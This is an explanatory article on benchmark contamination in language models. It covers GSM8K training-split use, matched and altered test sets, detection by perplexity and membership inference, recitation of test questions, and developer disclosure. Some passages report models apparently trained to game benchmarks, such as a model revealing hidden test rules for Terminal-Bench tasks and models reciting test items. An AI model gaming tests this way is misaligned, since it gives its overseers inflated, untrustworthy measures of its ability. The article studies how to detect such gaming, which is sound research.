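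The drops on GSM1k reached 8 points and varied by model family. Phi and Mistral models showed a drop at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini families showed little or none.

To test whether memorisation explained the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions and solutions, which is usually higher if the model has trained on that text. Across models, the rank correlation between this probability and the drop was 0.36. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the analysis section describes it as the correlation itself, which fits better with the other statistics there. If the analysis section is right, differences in probability account for only about 13% of the variation in how the models rank by drop.

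Three cases show why the relationship between the probability a model assigns to the test text and its drop in score is loose. The base version of Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test text the lowest probability of any model and the instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. A Mistral model trained with Math-Shepherd, a program that rates each step of a solution, assigned the text a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. The researchers suspect that information about correct solutions reached the model through the rating program. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data, but their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without any leak, by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

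Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2's GSM8K score was somewhat too high, but most of it reflected a real ability to solve this kind of problem.

### What GSM1k implies for GPT-4

The small gap for the GPT family is evidence that GPT-4's GSM8K score did not depend much on memorised test questions. At 92% accuracy, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so an effect of 1 or 2 points could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would not have.

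The two results agree, but they don't come from the same model. The 92.0% came from the base model of March 2023, while Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's public service between April and July 2024. OpenAI could have changed GPT-4's mathematical training in between.

GSM1k can't show how much the training split added to GPT-4's score. Familiarity with the task raises scores equally on GSM8K and GSM1k, so it leaves no gap between them. If GPT-4 had been trained without the split, it might have scored 91% on both or 75% on both, and its actual scores are consistent with either.

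The researchers offer two explanations for why the leading models had no gap. The models' developers may have kept the test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a strong model may have little to gain from the training split either. This agrees with Meta's trial on its largest Llama 3 model, but neither result measures GPT-4.

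### Altered tasks: MaxxBench

An evaluator can also keep a familiar task but change what it requires. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which does this with tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for AI agents that write software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those projects, to reduce the risk that the solutions end up in training data.

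MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of the tasks, for example by asking for file names in lower case. It changes the reference solutions and automatic checks to match. In November, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two recent models on both versions with the same software:

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
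| Score on the altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Fall in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

They ran each original task four times and each altered one twice. Random variation between runs can't explain falls this large, because it gives the differences a standard error of about 4 points at most.

The models may have learned habits that suit the original tasks, which would explain the drops in score. A model that has practised many similar tasks may start writing the usual solution and overlook the new requirement. Qin and colleagues interpret the drops this way, as a sign of training aimed at a benchmark, though not necessarily training on its test questions.

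Extra difficulty is another possible explanation. An added requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and a change to the starting code may make the problem harder. Human solving times and two older models showed that GSM1k's problems were no harder than the originals, but the comparison of the two coding agents has no such control. A model known to have had no practice on DeepSWE or similar tasks would provide one. If its score fell by 5 points, about 5 of the 13 or 16 points would be due to difficulty. Whatever the cause, scores on the original tasks overstate how well these models handle small variations of them.

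### New benchmarks of a known kind

A gain can also be limited to one benchmark. In fine-tuning experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, scores on MuSR, a story-reasoning benchmark, rose by up to 22 points. The gains largely carried over to MuSR questions left out of training, but accuracy on a separate control benchmark stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization".

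In programming, by contrast, the models trained on reworded MBPP questions also improved on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks. The skills in the two benchmarks overlap a great deal, so the result is evidence of improvement at writing short programs, not at software development in general. In DeepSeek's trial with multiple-choice questions, however, the gains did not carry over to trivia questions without answer options.

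Based on these results, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field next to each target benchmark. The model should score well above chance on the control. If it scores near chance, its score can hardly fall and may not rise if the model improves slightly, so an unchanged score would mean nothing.

The training data in these experiments consisted of reworded test questions rather than a training split, so in principle it was contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* argues that the question should be whether a model was trained on anything close enough in meaning to point to the right answer, not just whether it was trained on the exact test question. That is reasonable for questions that test a fact, because a paraphrase gives the fact away. It would go too far for GSM8K, where a training problem about eggs points to the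 method for a test problem about rolls, because a training split is meant to teach the method. For GSM8K, it is more useful to ask how far the method carries over.

### New kinds of task: FLAN and T0

The largest change from training to test comes when a model is tested on a kind of task that its developer deliberately left out of training. Two projects from 2021 did this systematically. Both fine-tuned a model on dozens of existing datasets, rewritten as instructions in ordinary language, and grouped the datasets by task, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment.

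Google's FLAN used a model with 137 billion parameters and about 60 datasets in 12 groups. To test the model on one group, Google fine-tuned it only on datasets from the other groups. For example, the version tested on inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, had not been fine-tuned on any inference dataset. Google tested it without giving it solved examples. Google repeated this for other groups, which required several versions of the model.

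BigScience, a research collaboration, trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. The researchers chose four groups of tasks in advance and kept them out of the training entirely, so they could test a single model on all four. The groups were inference, sentence completion, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and telling apart different meanings of a word.

Both did well on the held-out groups. With no solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. But on common-sense and pronoun tasks that ask for the rest of a sentence, FLAN beat its own starting model on only three of seven datasets. The gain also depended on model size, since fine-tuning lowered held-out scores when Google tried it on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

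The strength of such a test depends on how the researchers group the tasks. If two sentences have the same meaning, each follows from the other, so practice at spotting paraphrases is also practice at inference. For this reason, Google also removed the paraphrase datasets whenever it tested inference, but T0's training kept them. T0's inference results therefore come from a model that had practised a closely related task, and they are weaker evidence of generalisation to a new kind of task than the word "held-out" suggests.

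The same problem arises with HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. T0's researchers classed it as sentence completion and held it out of training. But they trained T0 on Cosmos QA, whose multiple-choice questions about everyday situations also require common sense. Google left Cosmos QA out of training when it tested common-sense tasks.

A model can learn a question format from one group of tasks and use it on another, even when the groups' content differs. FLAN's instructions listed the possible answers for every classification task, whatever its group, so a model tested on inference had already practised choosing from a list many thousands of times. Judging by the Chinese reading test in the 2023 experiment, that practice alone could raise scores a lot. A later section covers an experiment that tests this by rewriting other benchmarks as multiple-choice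 questions.

Earlier training can undermine a held-out group too. The original T5 had trained on inference datasets during pre-training, so holding them out of a later stage would have achieved little. T0's researchers started from a descendant of T5 version 1.1, which Google had pre-trained only on web text. A current frontier model may have no such starting point, because its training covers almost every established kind of task and an outside evaluator can't remove any of them. Evaluators then have to find new kinds of task in new benchmarks, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, and these stay new only until developers start training on similar ones.

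### Which claims each test supports

The table gives the most that a high score on each kind of test can show, assuming that the test questions themselves are clean.

| Test | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own test split | The model can solve new questions from this benchmark | How much it relied on the training split |
| New questions matched to the old ones, such as GSM1k | The old score doesn't depend much on memorised test questions | Whether the ability is limited to this format and range of problems |
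| Altered versions of known tasks, such as MaxxBench | The model responds to what the task asks for, not just to its familiar form | Whether it can handle tasks unlike the originals |
| Another benchmark of the same kind, such as HumanEval after training on MBPP | The gain isn't limited to one benchmark | Whether it extends to other kinds of task |
| A held-out kind of task, as in FLAN and T0 | Practice on some tasks helps with others | How different the tasks really are in content and format |

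A low score on a new test is harder to interpret because the test may be more difficult. The human solving times for GSM1k and the control benchmark for MuSR are useful for checking this. For GPT-4, the evidence goes only as far as the second row. It supports the claim that the model could solve new grade-school problems about as well as its GSM8K score indicated, but doesn't show that it could have done so without training on GSM8K.

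## Can outsiders find out what a model trained on?

Outsiders can often tell whether a model trained heavily on a benchmark's training split, as long as they can see the probability it assigns to each token. They can seldom tell whether it trained on a particular problem, and none of the methods below shows how many passes the developer made over the split or at what stage of training. Many commercial models return only text, which rules out most of these methods, so readers depend largely on what the developer discloses.

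### Comparing the training split with the test split

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of undocumented use of benchmark data in 31 models from 2023 and early 2024. They used two measures to compare how well each model predicted the text of the training and test splits of GSM8K and MATH.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *t* tokens, after reading everything before it, then

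perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ) / *t*).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1 on that text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its perplexity on them is about 2.5. Xu and colleagues calculated perplexity only on the solutions, because some developers don't train their models to predict the questions.

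N-gram accuracy is the share of short passages that a model completes word for word. The researchers picked five random starting points in each problem, gave the model all the text before each point, and checked whether it produced exactly the next five tokens. A competent model might correctly continue "She packs 18 ÷" in the baker problem by doing the arithmetic, but it can hardly work out that "A baker fills 4" continues with "trays with 12 rolls each". This measure needs only the model's text output, so it can also work with commercial models.

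On GSM8K, the results for some of the models were:

| Model | 5-gram accuracy, training split | 5-gram accuracy, test split | Perplexity, training split | Perplexity, test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 61.3% | 38.7% | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Qwen-7B | 38.5% | 22.3% | 2.14 | 2.77 |
| Aquila2-34B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 1.50 | 2.04 |
| InternLM2-20B | 36.4% | 21.0% | 1.66 | 2.82 |
| InternLM2-20B-Base | 13.5% | 13.8% | 4.21 | 4.13 |
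| Llama 2 7B | 15.4% | 15.0% | 3.59 | 3.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 17.1% | 3.22 | 3.19 |

The same pool of writers composed both splits, so a model that has trained on neither should predict them equally well, as Llama 2 and Mistral did. Arithmetic skill or familiarity with the problems' style would help with both. If a model predicts the training problems much better than those in the other split, it has probably trained on the training problems or close copies of them.

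The two InternLM2 models support this reading. The base version had no gap, but the version with further training on science and mathematics had one of the largest. Xu and colleagues suspected that this further training included GSM8K's training split. About half of the 31 models showed signs of having trained on benchmark training data.

### What the gap leaves out

The gap measures memorisation but not task familiarity, and a developer's own comparison of used and held-back problems has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues' results show this, though they don't draw attention to it. To check their method, they trained Mistral 7B 20 times on 1,000 GSM8K problems and compared these with 1,000 others. Perplexity fell from 3.25 to 1.34 on the training problems and from 3.20 to 1.58 on the others. About 85% of the improvement also appeared on new problems, so it did not contribute to the gap.

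A model that trained on both splits may also show no gap between them, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write three paraphrases of each problem and compared the model's perplexity on the originals and the paraphrases. On MATH, Qwen-14B had a perplexity of 1.26 on the training solutions and 1.44 on the test solutions, a small gap, but about 2.4 on the paraphrases of either. For Mistral 7B, perplexity on the originals and paraphrases differed by only 0.3. Qwen-14B had probably trained on text from both splits, although its training data could have included MATH's competition problems from elsewhere on the web.

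N-gram accuracy can miss training data that was reformatted. ChatGLM2 often predicted a boxed answer where GSM8K has a line with four hash signs and a number, which suggests that it trained on a reformatted version. Perplexity was less sensitive to reformatting and gave ChatGLM2 the fifth-largest gap of the 31 models.

No fixed threshold separates exposed models from clean ones. Xu and colleagues ranked the models by a relative measure, which can exaggerate tiny differences. Phi-2 ranked just below Qwen-1.8B by 10-gram accuracy, although it scored only 1.8 points higher on the original training problems than on the paraphrases, while Qwen-1.8B scored 32 points higher.

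### Adding newly written problems

*Skywork* (2023), a report on a Chinese and English language model, had already used a third set of problems for comparison. The model's developers had GPT-4 write new problems in the style of GSM8K. They then calculated the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 14 models on all three sets, taking each question and its solution together.

| Model | Training split | Test split | GPT-4's problems |
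|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

A lower loss on the training split than on the test split suggests that the model trained on the training split. A lower loss on the test split than on problems written by GPT-4 suggests that test questions leaked as well. Aquila2-34B showed the second pattern most clearly, and *Skywork* called it an anomaly that needed further study. Xu and colleagues later wrote that the model was known to have accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, so the comparison had detected a real leak.

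The gaps here are larger than those Xu and colleagues found. For Qwen-14B, the difference between the splits is 0.61, compared with 0.20 for the solutions alone on the same scale. This is probably because a model can derive much of a solution from the question but has to remember the question's names and numbers.

The method can miss training on text similar to the benchmark tasks, as the last row of the table shows. Skywork's developers deliberately trained their model on such text. In a side experiment, one billion tokens of it raised an early version's GSM8K score from 6.9% to 40.7%. Yet the finished model had almost the same loss on all three sets, so an outsider looking only for gaps would have grouped it with Llama 2, which scored about half as well on GSM8K.

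### Why tests for single problems are weak

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It is much harder than comparing two splits, because some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them.

Suppose that training on a problem lowers its loss by 0.1 on average, while losses vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a researcher compares 3,000 training problems with 1,319 test problems, the difference of 0.1 is about ten times its standard error, so it is easy to detect. But if the researcher compares one problem of each kind, the one with the lower loss is the training problem only 59% of the time.

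That percentage, written as a fraction, is called the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measures how well one of the best methods can detect whether a model trained on a given text. The method compares the target model's loss on the text with the losses of other models, some trained on the text and some not. The researchers trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and compared each target with 128 of them.

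After one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on model size. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.62 after one pass and 0.74 after two passes over half as much data. Texts that came later in training tended to be easier to detect. Few outsiders could afford to train 128 copies of a frontier model, so their tests will usually be weaker than this one.

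### GSM8K is an exception

Methods that don't need extra models usually do poorly too. *OLMo-Detect* tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The methods had to distinguish texts in that data from outside texts matched for wording and, where possible, date and quality. The two best methods each had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them simply compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression.

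GSM8K's training problems were much easier to detect than most other data. The compression method's AUC on them was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter one, and 0.98 and 1.00 for OLMo 3 models of the same sizes. A control that used only the problems' wording, without the model, did no better than guessing.

The number of copies doesn't fully explain the difference. Each GSM8K problem in the comparison occurred about six times in the training data, but web pages that occurred nine times were much harder to detect. OLMo 2 also trained on many MetaMathQA rewordings of GSM8K problems, which may have strengthened its memorization of the originals.

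When the researchers stopped matching the texts, some AUCs rose by as much as 0.42 and others fell by as much as 0.31, because a test can respond to a text's style or age instead of its presence in the training data. The imitation problems GPT-4 wrote for the *Skywork* comparison could distort results in the same way. The Data Contamination Quiz, which Golchin and Surdeanu had tested on GSM8K's training split, had an average AUC of 0.49 on OLMo 2. The quiz works by asking the model questions, so it can be used on commercial models that return only text. It may do better on more capable models, but it needs to be validated on a model with known training data before anyone relies much on its results.

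### From a flagged problem to a probability

Even a fairly accurate test can leave a lot of doubt about whether a model has seen a particular problem. In the earlier example of a 7,500-problem split with a fifth held back and 0.5 draws per remaining problem, the model has seen 31.5% of the problems. A hypothetical test might flag 20% of the problems the model has seen and 5% of those it has not.

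- Of about 2,360 seen problems, the test flags 472.
- Of about 5,140 unseen problems, it flags 257.
- The chance that a flagged problem was seen is therefore 472 / (472 + 257), or about 65%.

An unflagged problem still had about a 28% chance of having been seen, only slightly below the 31.5% before the test. These probabilities also depend on the share of the split that the model has seen. If that share were 5%, a flagged problem would have only a 17% chance of having been seen, compared with 90% if the share were 69%. Outsiders usually don't know the share, and it is one of the things they are trying to find out.

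The table below converts the AUCs from *OLMo-Detect* into rough estimates of error rates. It assumes that the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, and sets the threshold so that the test flags 5% of unseen texts. The last column again assumes that the model has seen 31.5% of the problems.

| Case | AUC | Seen texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text was seen |
|---|---|---|---|
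| Best average result over all kinds of text | 0.68 | 16% | 60% |
| GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B | 0.89 | 54% | 83% |
| GSM8K, OLMo 2 32B | 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

So the hypothetical 20% was slightly optimistic for ordinary text and far too low for GSM8K in OLMo 2. To set the threshold, an evaluator needs similar problems that the model certainly hasn't trained on. GSM8K's test split can work if it is clean.

### Models that recite test questions

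Some models reveal their training data by writing it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 paper that also ran the MaxxBench comparison, looked for this in four base models (models before fine-tuning) on 20 benchmarks. The procedure was:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it continue after its answer until it reaches a fixed length limit, instead of stopping it there.
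3. Compare any further questions it writes with the rest of the test set, leaving out those in the prompt.

A question counted as a match only if the model had written all of it, including any answer options or accompanying passage, along with the benchmark's own answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but paraphrases didn't count. For programming tasks, the model had to reproduce the whole reference program, and for GSM8K it had to reproduce the question and the final number.

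| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval questions recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with no credit for recited questions | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

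After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE model wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example". This is very strong evidence of contamination, because a model couldn't have worked out that text from the prompt.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls the last row the Anti-Hack score. It counts every recited question as wrong and keeps the total number of questions the same. ERNIE drops from first place to last by this measure.

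The zero-credit score is deliberately harsh. It gives no credit for recited questions, so it doesn't estimate how a clean model would do. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only about a fifth of the questions were still eligible for credit, so the highest possible score was about 20%. ERNIE got about 86% of the eligible questions right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. On GPQA, the figures are about 50% and 76%. Recall may therefore have helped much more on GPQA, unless the recited questions were also easier. ERNIE may also have trained on some of the remaining questions without reciting them.

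The rule can also produce false matches. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one can often produce the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it. The researchers warned readers not to treat these matches as leaks, but still removed credit for them, which accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points the DeepSeek model lost.

The researchers also looked for recall in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agentic model. They asked it to list its instructions for tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. On 34 of 66 tasks, an automatic judge found that the list included rules from the hidden tests that the instructions never mentioned. The earlier Kimi K3 did this on 6 tasks. In a task about harmonising a melody, the newer model gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. The model may have guessed some of these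 rules, but guessing is unlikely to explain such a large increase between the two versions.

### Why training on a split may leave no such trace

The continuation test looked only for test questions, so a model could have written out many problems from GSM8K's training split without raising the count. Researchers could search the output for training problems instead, but they would probably miss a split that made up only a small part of a large training mix.

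To recite a problem, a model must reproduce a long run of tokens exactly, including arbitrary names and numbers. After 20 passes over 1,000 GSM8K problems, the Mistral model in the control experiment correctly completed only 51% of five-token passages from them. A 100-token problem contains 20 such passages, so if the successes were independent, the model would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. That estimate is rough because some problems are much easier to recite than others, but a model that has trained on a problem only once or twice will usually have memorized it far less well than after 20 passes.

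The arrangement of the data probably matters too. ERNIE generated the test questions in their original order, which suggests that its training data contained large parts of the test files in sequence. If a developer scatters single problems among web pages, the model doesn't learn which problem comes next. Training on them can still make the model more familiar with the task and raise its score.

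The researchers note that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data was clean. Finding none is even less informative for the training split.

### What developers disclose

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined how developers report train-test overlap, the extent to which a model was trained on the data used to test it. Developers had made information about overlap public for only 9 of 30 models, by releasing the training data under open licences for 4 and publishing overlap statistics and their method for the other 5. The researchers obtained information about another 3 by contacting developers. The researchers argue that developers should publish overlap statistics, training data or both whenever they report results on a public test set.

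Overlap statistics would help readers judge contamination, but they don't show whether the developer used the training split. If two models have trained on no test questions, their developers can both truthfully report an overlap of 0%, even if one model trained on no GSM8K data and the other went through the training split 20 times. OpenAI's check of GSM8K's test questions could not have revealed its use of the training split, which readers know about only because OpenAI disclosed it separately. Of the two options that Zhang, Klyman and colleagues propose, only releasing the training data would show whether a developer used the split.

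Decontamination statements have a similar limit. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 records of an AI agent doing professional tasks at the command line. They report "rigorous benchmark decontamination before training" and refer readers to an appendix for details.

Decontaminating those records doesn't change what Qwen3.5-27B had already trained on, or remove what DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the records, may have learned from benchmarks. Zou and colleagues also report scores for the original Qwen model. Earlier exposure affects both versions, so the difference between their scores is better evidence about the new data than the final score alone.

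The Benchmark Transparency Card, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, comes closer to what readers need. It is a form for developers to fill in when they release a model. For each benchmark, they report whether the model trained on the training, validation or test set, how many examples it used and in what form, and whether they paraphrased or otherwise altered the examples. They also report whether they used the benchmark to choose training settings, which can raise a score even if no benchmark text enters the training data. But the card has no specific questions about repetitions, the stage of training or held-back examples.

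### What a sufficient statement would contain

A developer could cover the important points in a few lines. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example for GSM8K | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Training split, with solutions; no test questions | Separates permitted training from contamination |
| Amount | 5,978 of 7,473 problems | Limits how many problems the model can have seen |
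| Repetitions | 4 passes over each problem | Separates brief exposure from something close to tuning |
| Stage | Last 5% of pre-training, none afterwards | Data near the end usually has more influence |
| Derived data | 150,000 rewordings of the used problems | May far outweigh the original split |
| Holdout list | Positions of the 1,495 unused problems in the public file | Lets outsiders measure memorisation |

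The holdout list would take only a few kilobytes. The entry for derived data should also name any model that wrote the examples, since that model may have trained on the benchmark.

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld how it had built GPT-4's dataset. These reasons are less convincing for the benchmark data than for the dataset as a whole. Anyone can download GSM8K, so stating how much of it a model trained on reveals nothing dangerous. It might give competitors a small hint about how to train a model, but OpenAI had already disclosed that it used the training split.

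Some developers may not know everything their models trained on, since they may have unintentionally included GSM8K-derived problems from public collections. To find out, they would first have to trace where the problems in those collections came from.

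## How can models with different exposure be compared?

If one model trained on GSM8K's training split and another did not, a reader who knows this still can't correct their scores, because the training may have added 1 point or 20. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing, since evaluators can't undo a model's earlier training.

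"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares this practice to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics were held in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, the organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than forbidding it.

The comparison assumes that training on problems similar to the benchmark's has diminishing returns. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 65%, and both then train on the same large set of similar problems. If both end up at 84%, B probably scored lower at first only because it had trained on fewer such problems. If A reaches 84% and B only 70%, A is probably better for some other reason.

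### Measuring the lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. In late 2023, developers began to report practices such as mixing instruction data into pre-training, which can amount to training on the test task.

Newer models may also score higher because their developers used more computing power. The researchers therefore estimated each model's pre-training compute *C* as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives a number of basic arithmetic operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

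*A* = *a* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *tN* + *r*

- *A* is the model's accuracy.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 for MMLU and practically 0 for GSM8K.
- *c* is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. Below that point, the max(0, …) term is zero.
- *a* is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log *C*.
- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
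- *t* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

The full equation also has a noise term for whatever the other terms don't explain.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, *c* is 22 and *t* is 0.07. With 10²³ operations, an older model would score 0.2 + 0.25 = 45% on MMLU and a newer one would score 52%. The older model would need about 2.2 times as much compute to reach 52%.

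The equation assumes, as a simplification, that newer models have the same lead at every level of compute, but it explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. To judge whether *t* could be due to chance, the researchers grouped models by family, because models from the same developer tend to share data and methods.

At equal training compute, newer models scored on average 7.3 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, so larger training budgets don't explain the gaps.

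### After the same training

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes over data related to each benchmark:

- **For MMLU**, they used its auxiliary training set of about 100,000 questions.
- **For GSM8K**, they combined MetaMathQA with Orca-Math, another collection of mathematics problems, for about 600,000 examples in total.

Through MetaMathQA, every model had heavy exposure to reworded GSM8K training problems.

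After this training, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing rose by more than 10 points. Rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21.

The fine-tuning may have suited older models better. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 family, got worse at first, so the researchers lowered the learning rate for those models. They also repeated the MMLU comparison, trying five learning rates for each newer model and keeping the best result, while leaving the older models as they were. This moved the difference only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

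Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, and so did grouping the models by training language instead of date. Models trained on English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after the common training.

### Creating the lead on purpose

If practice explains the newer models' lead, practice should be able to produce a similar lead among older models, and the adjustment should remove it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this in three steps:

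1. They took the models from before November 2023 and made a fine-tuned copy of each of the larger ones, with a single pass over the task data.
2. They compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had.
3. They fine-tuned both groups further on the same data. The difference shrank to about 0.6 points.

The last step matters most to anyone who wants to use the method, because the researchers had themselves arranged which models were exposed to the training data, and the adjustment removed the advantage those models had.

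They also tested whether a program could tell newer models from older ones by compute and accuracy alone. On GSM8K, it was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned versions, this fell to 52.5%. The newer models' scores therefore looked much like those of the fine-tuned older models, which is good evidence that task-specific training could have caused the newer models' lead. It doesn't prove that it did, since better general training data might produce the same scores.

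### Changing the question format

The other check changed the test instead of the models. There are two common ways to score a model on a question with four possible answers:

- **Multiple choice.** The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model picks a letter. MMLU normally uses this format.
- **Cloze.** The prompt contains only the question. The evaluator measures how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation and takes the most probable one as its choice.

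Cloze scoring requires no practice with lettered options. The researchers used it for HellaSwag and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, and found no significant lead for newer models. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Fine-tuning every model on MMLU's auxiliary training set removed the lead again.

With cloze scoring on MMLU, the newer models' lead became small and was no longer significant. Much of the original lead therefore came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, not from greater knowledge.

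This is the most convincing evidence in the study, because the questions stayed the same and only their format changed. If newer models had memorised the facts in MMLU's test questions, some of their lead should have remained under cloze scoring. A model might still have memorised the answer letters, but that can't explain the lead on newly reformatted ARC and HellaSwag questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that adjustment data only has to resemble the task, not the test set. Their HellaSwag result supports this better than their ARC result, because MMLU's auxiliary set includes ARC's own training questions.

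Cloze scoring can also reduce the effect of practice, and it needs no fine-tuning. But it needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't return, and it may not suit models of every size. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of testing 26 small models and three larger ones in four languages. They found that the best task format depends on model size, which makes it harder to choose one format for comparing small models with large ones.

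### Where the adjustment was incomplete

The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks, using the models they had already fine-tuned. Before the adjustment, newer models scored higher than older ones on all five, including GPQA and MuSR, which the makers of a public leaderboard had chosen partly because they were unlikely to be contaminated.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead after the adjustment |
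|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | at most 0.2 points, not significant |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | at most 0.2 points, not significant |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 40% smaller, not significant |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 33% smaller, still significant |
| MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 19% smaller, still significant |

The remaining leads could reflect real improvements or unsuitable training data. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the adjusted lead from 2.4 to 1.6 points, and the lead was no longer significant, so the mismatch explains at least part of the original lead. If a lead remains after the adjustment, an evaluator should first check whether the training data matched the task.

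### Emergent abilities

Some abilities appear to be "emergent", meaning that models score no better than guessing up to a certain size, then improve quickly. Practice changes the size at which this happens. On MMLU, older models began to beat guessing at about 10²² training operations, roughly the compute used for Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 examples, they began to beat guessing at 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the compute used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

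The relationship between log compute and accuracy also became much closer to linear, with a straight line explaining 95% of the variation, up from 63%. The apparent jump at larger sizes had therefore come partly from small models being unable to handle the format. The closer fit makes it easier to predict a large model's score from those of small ones, as long as all of them get the same training first.

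### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

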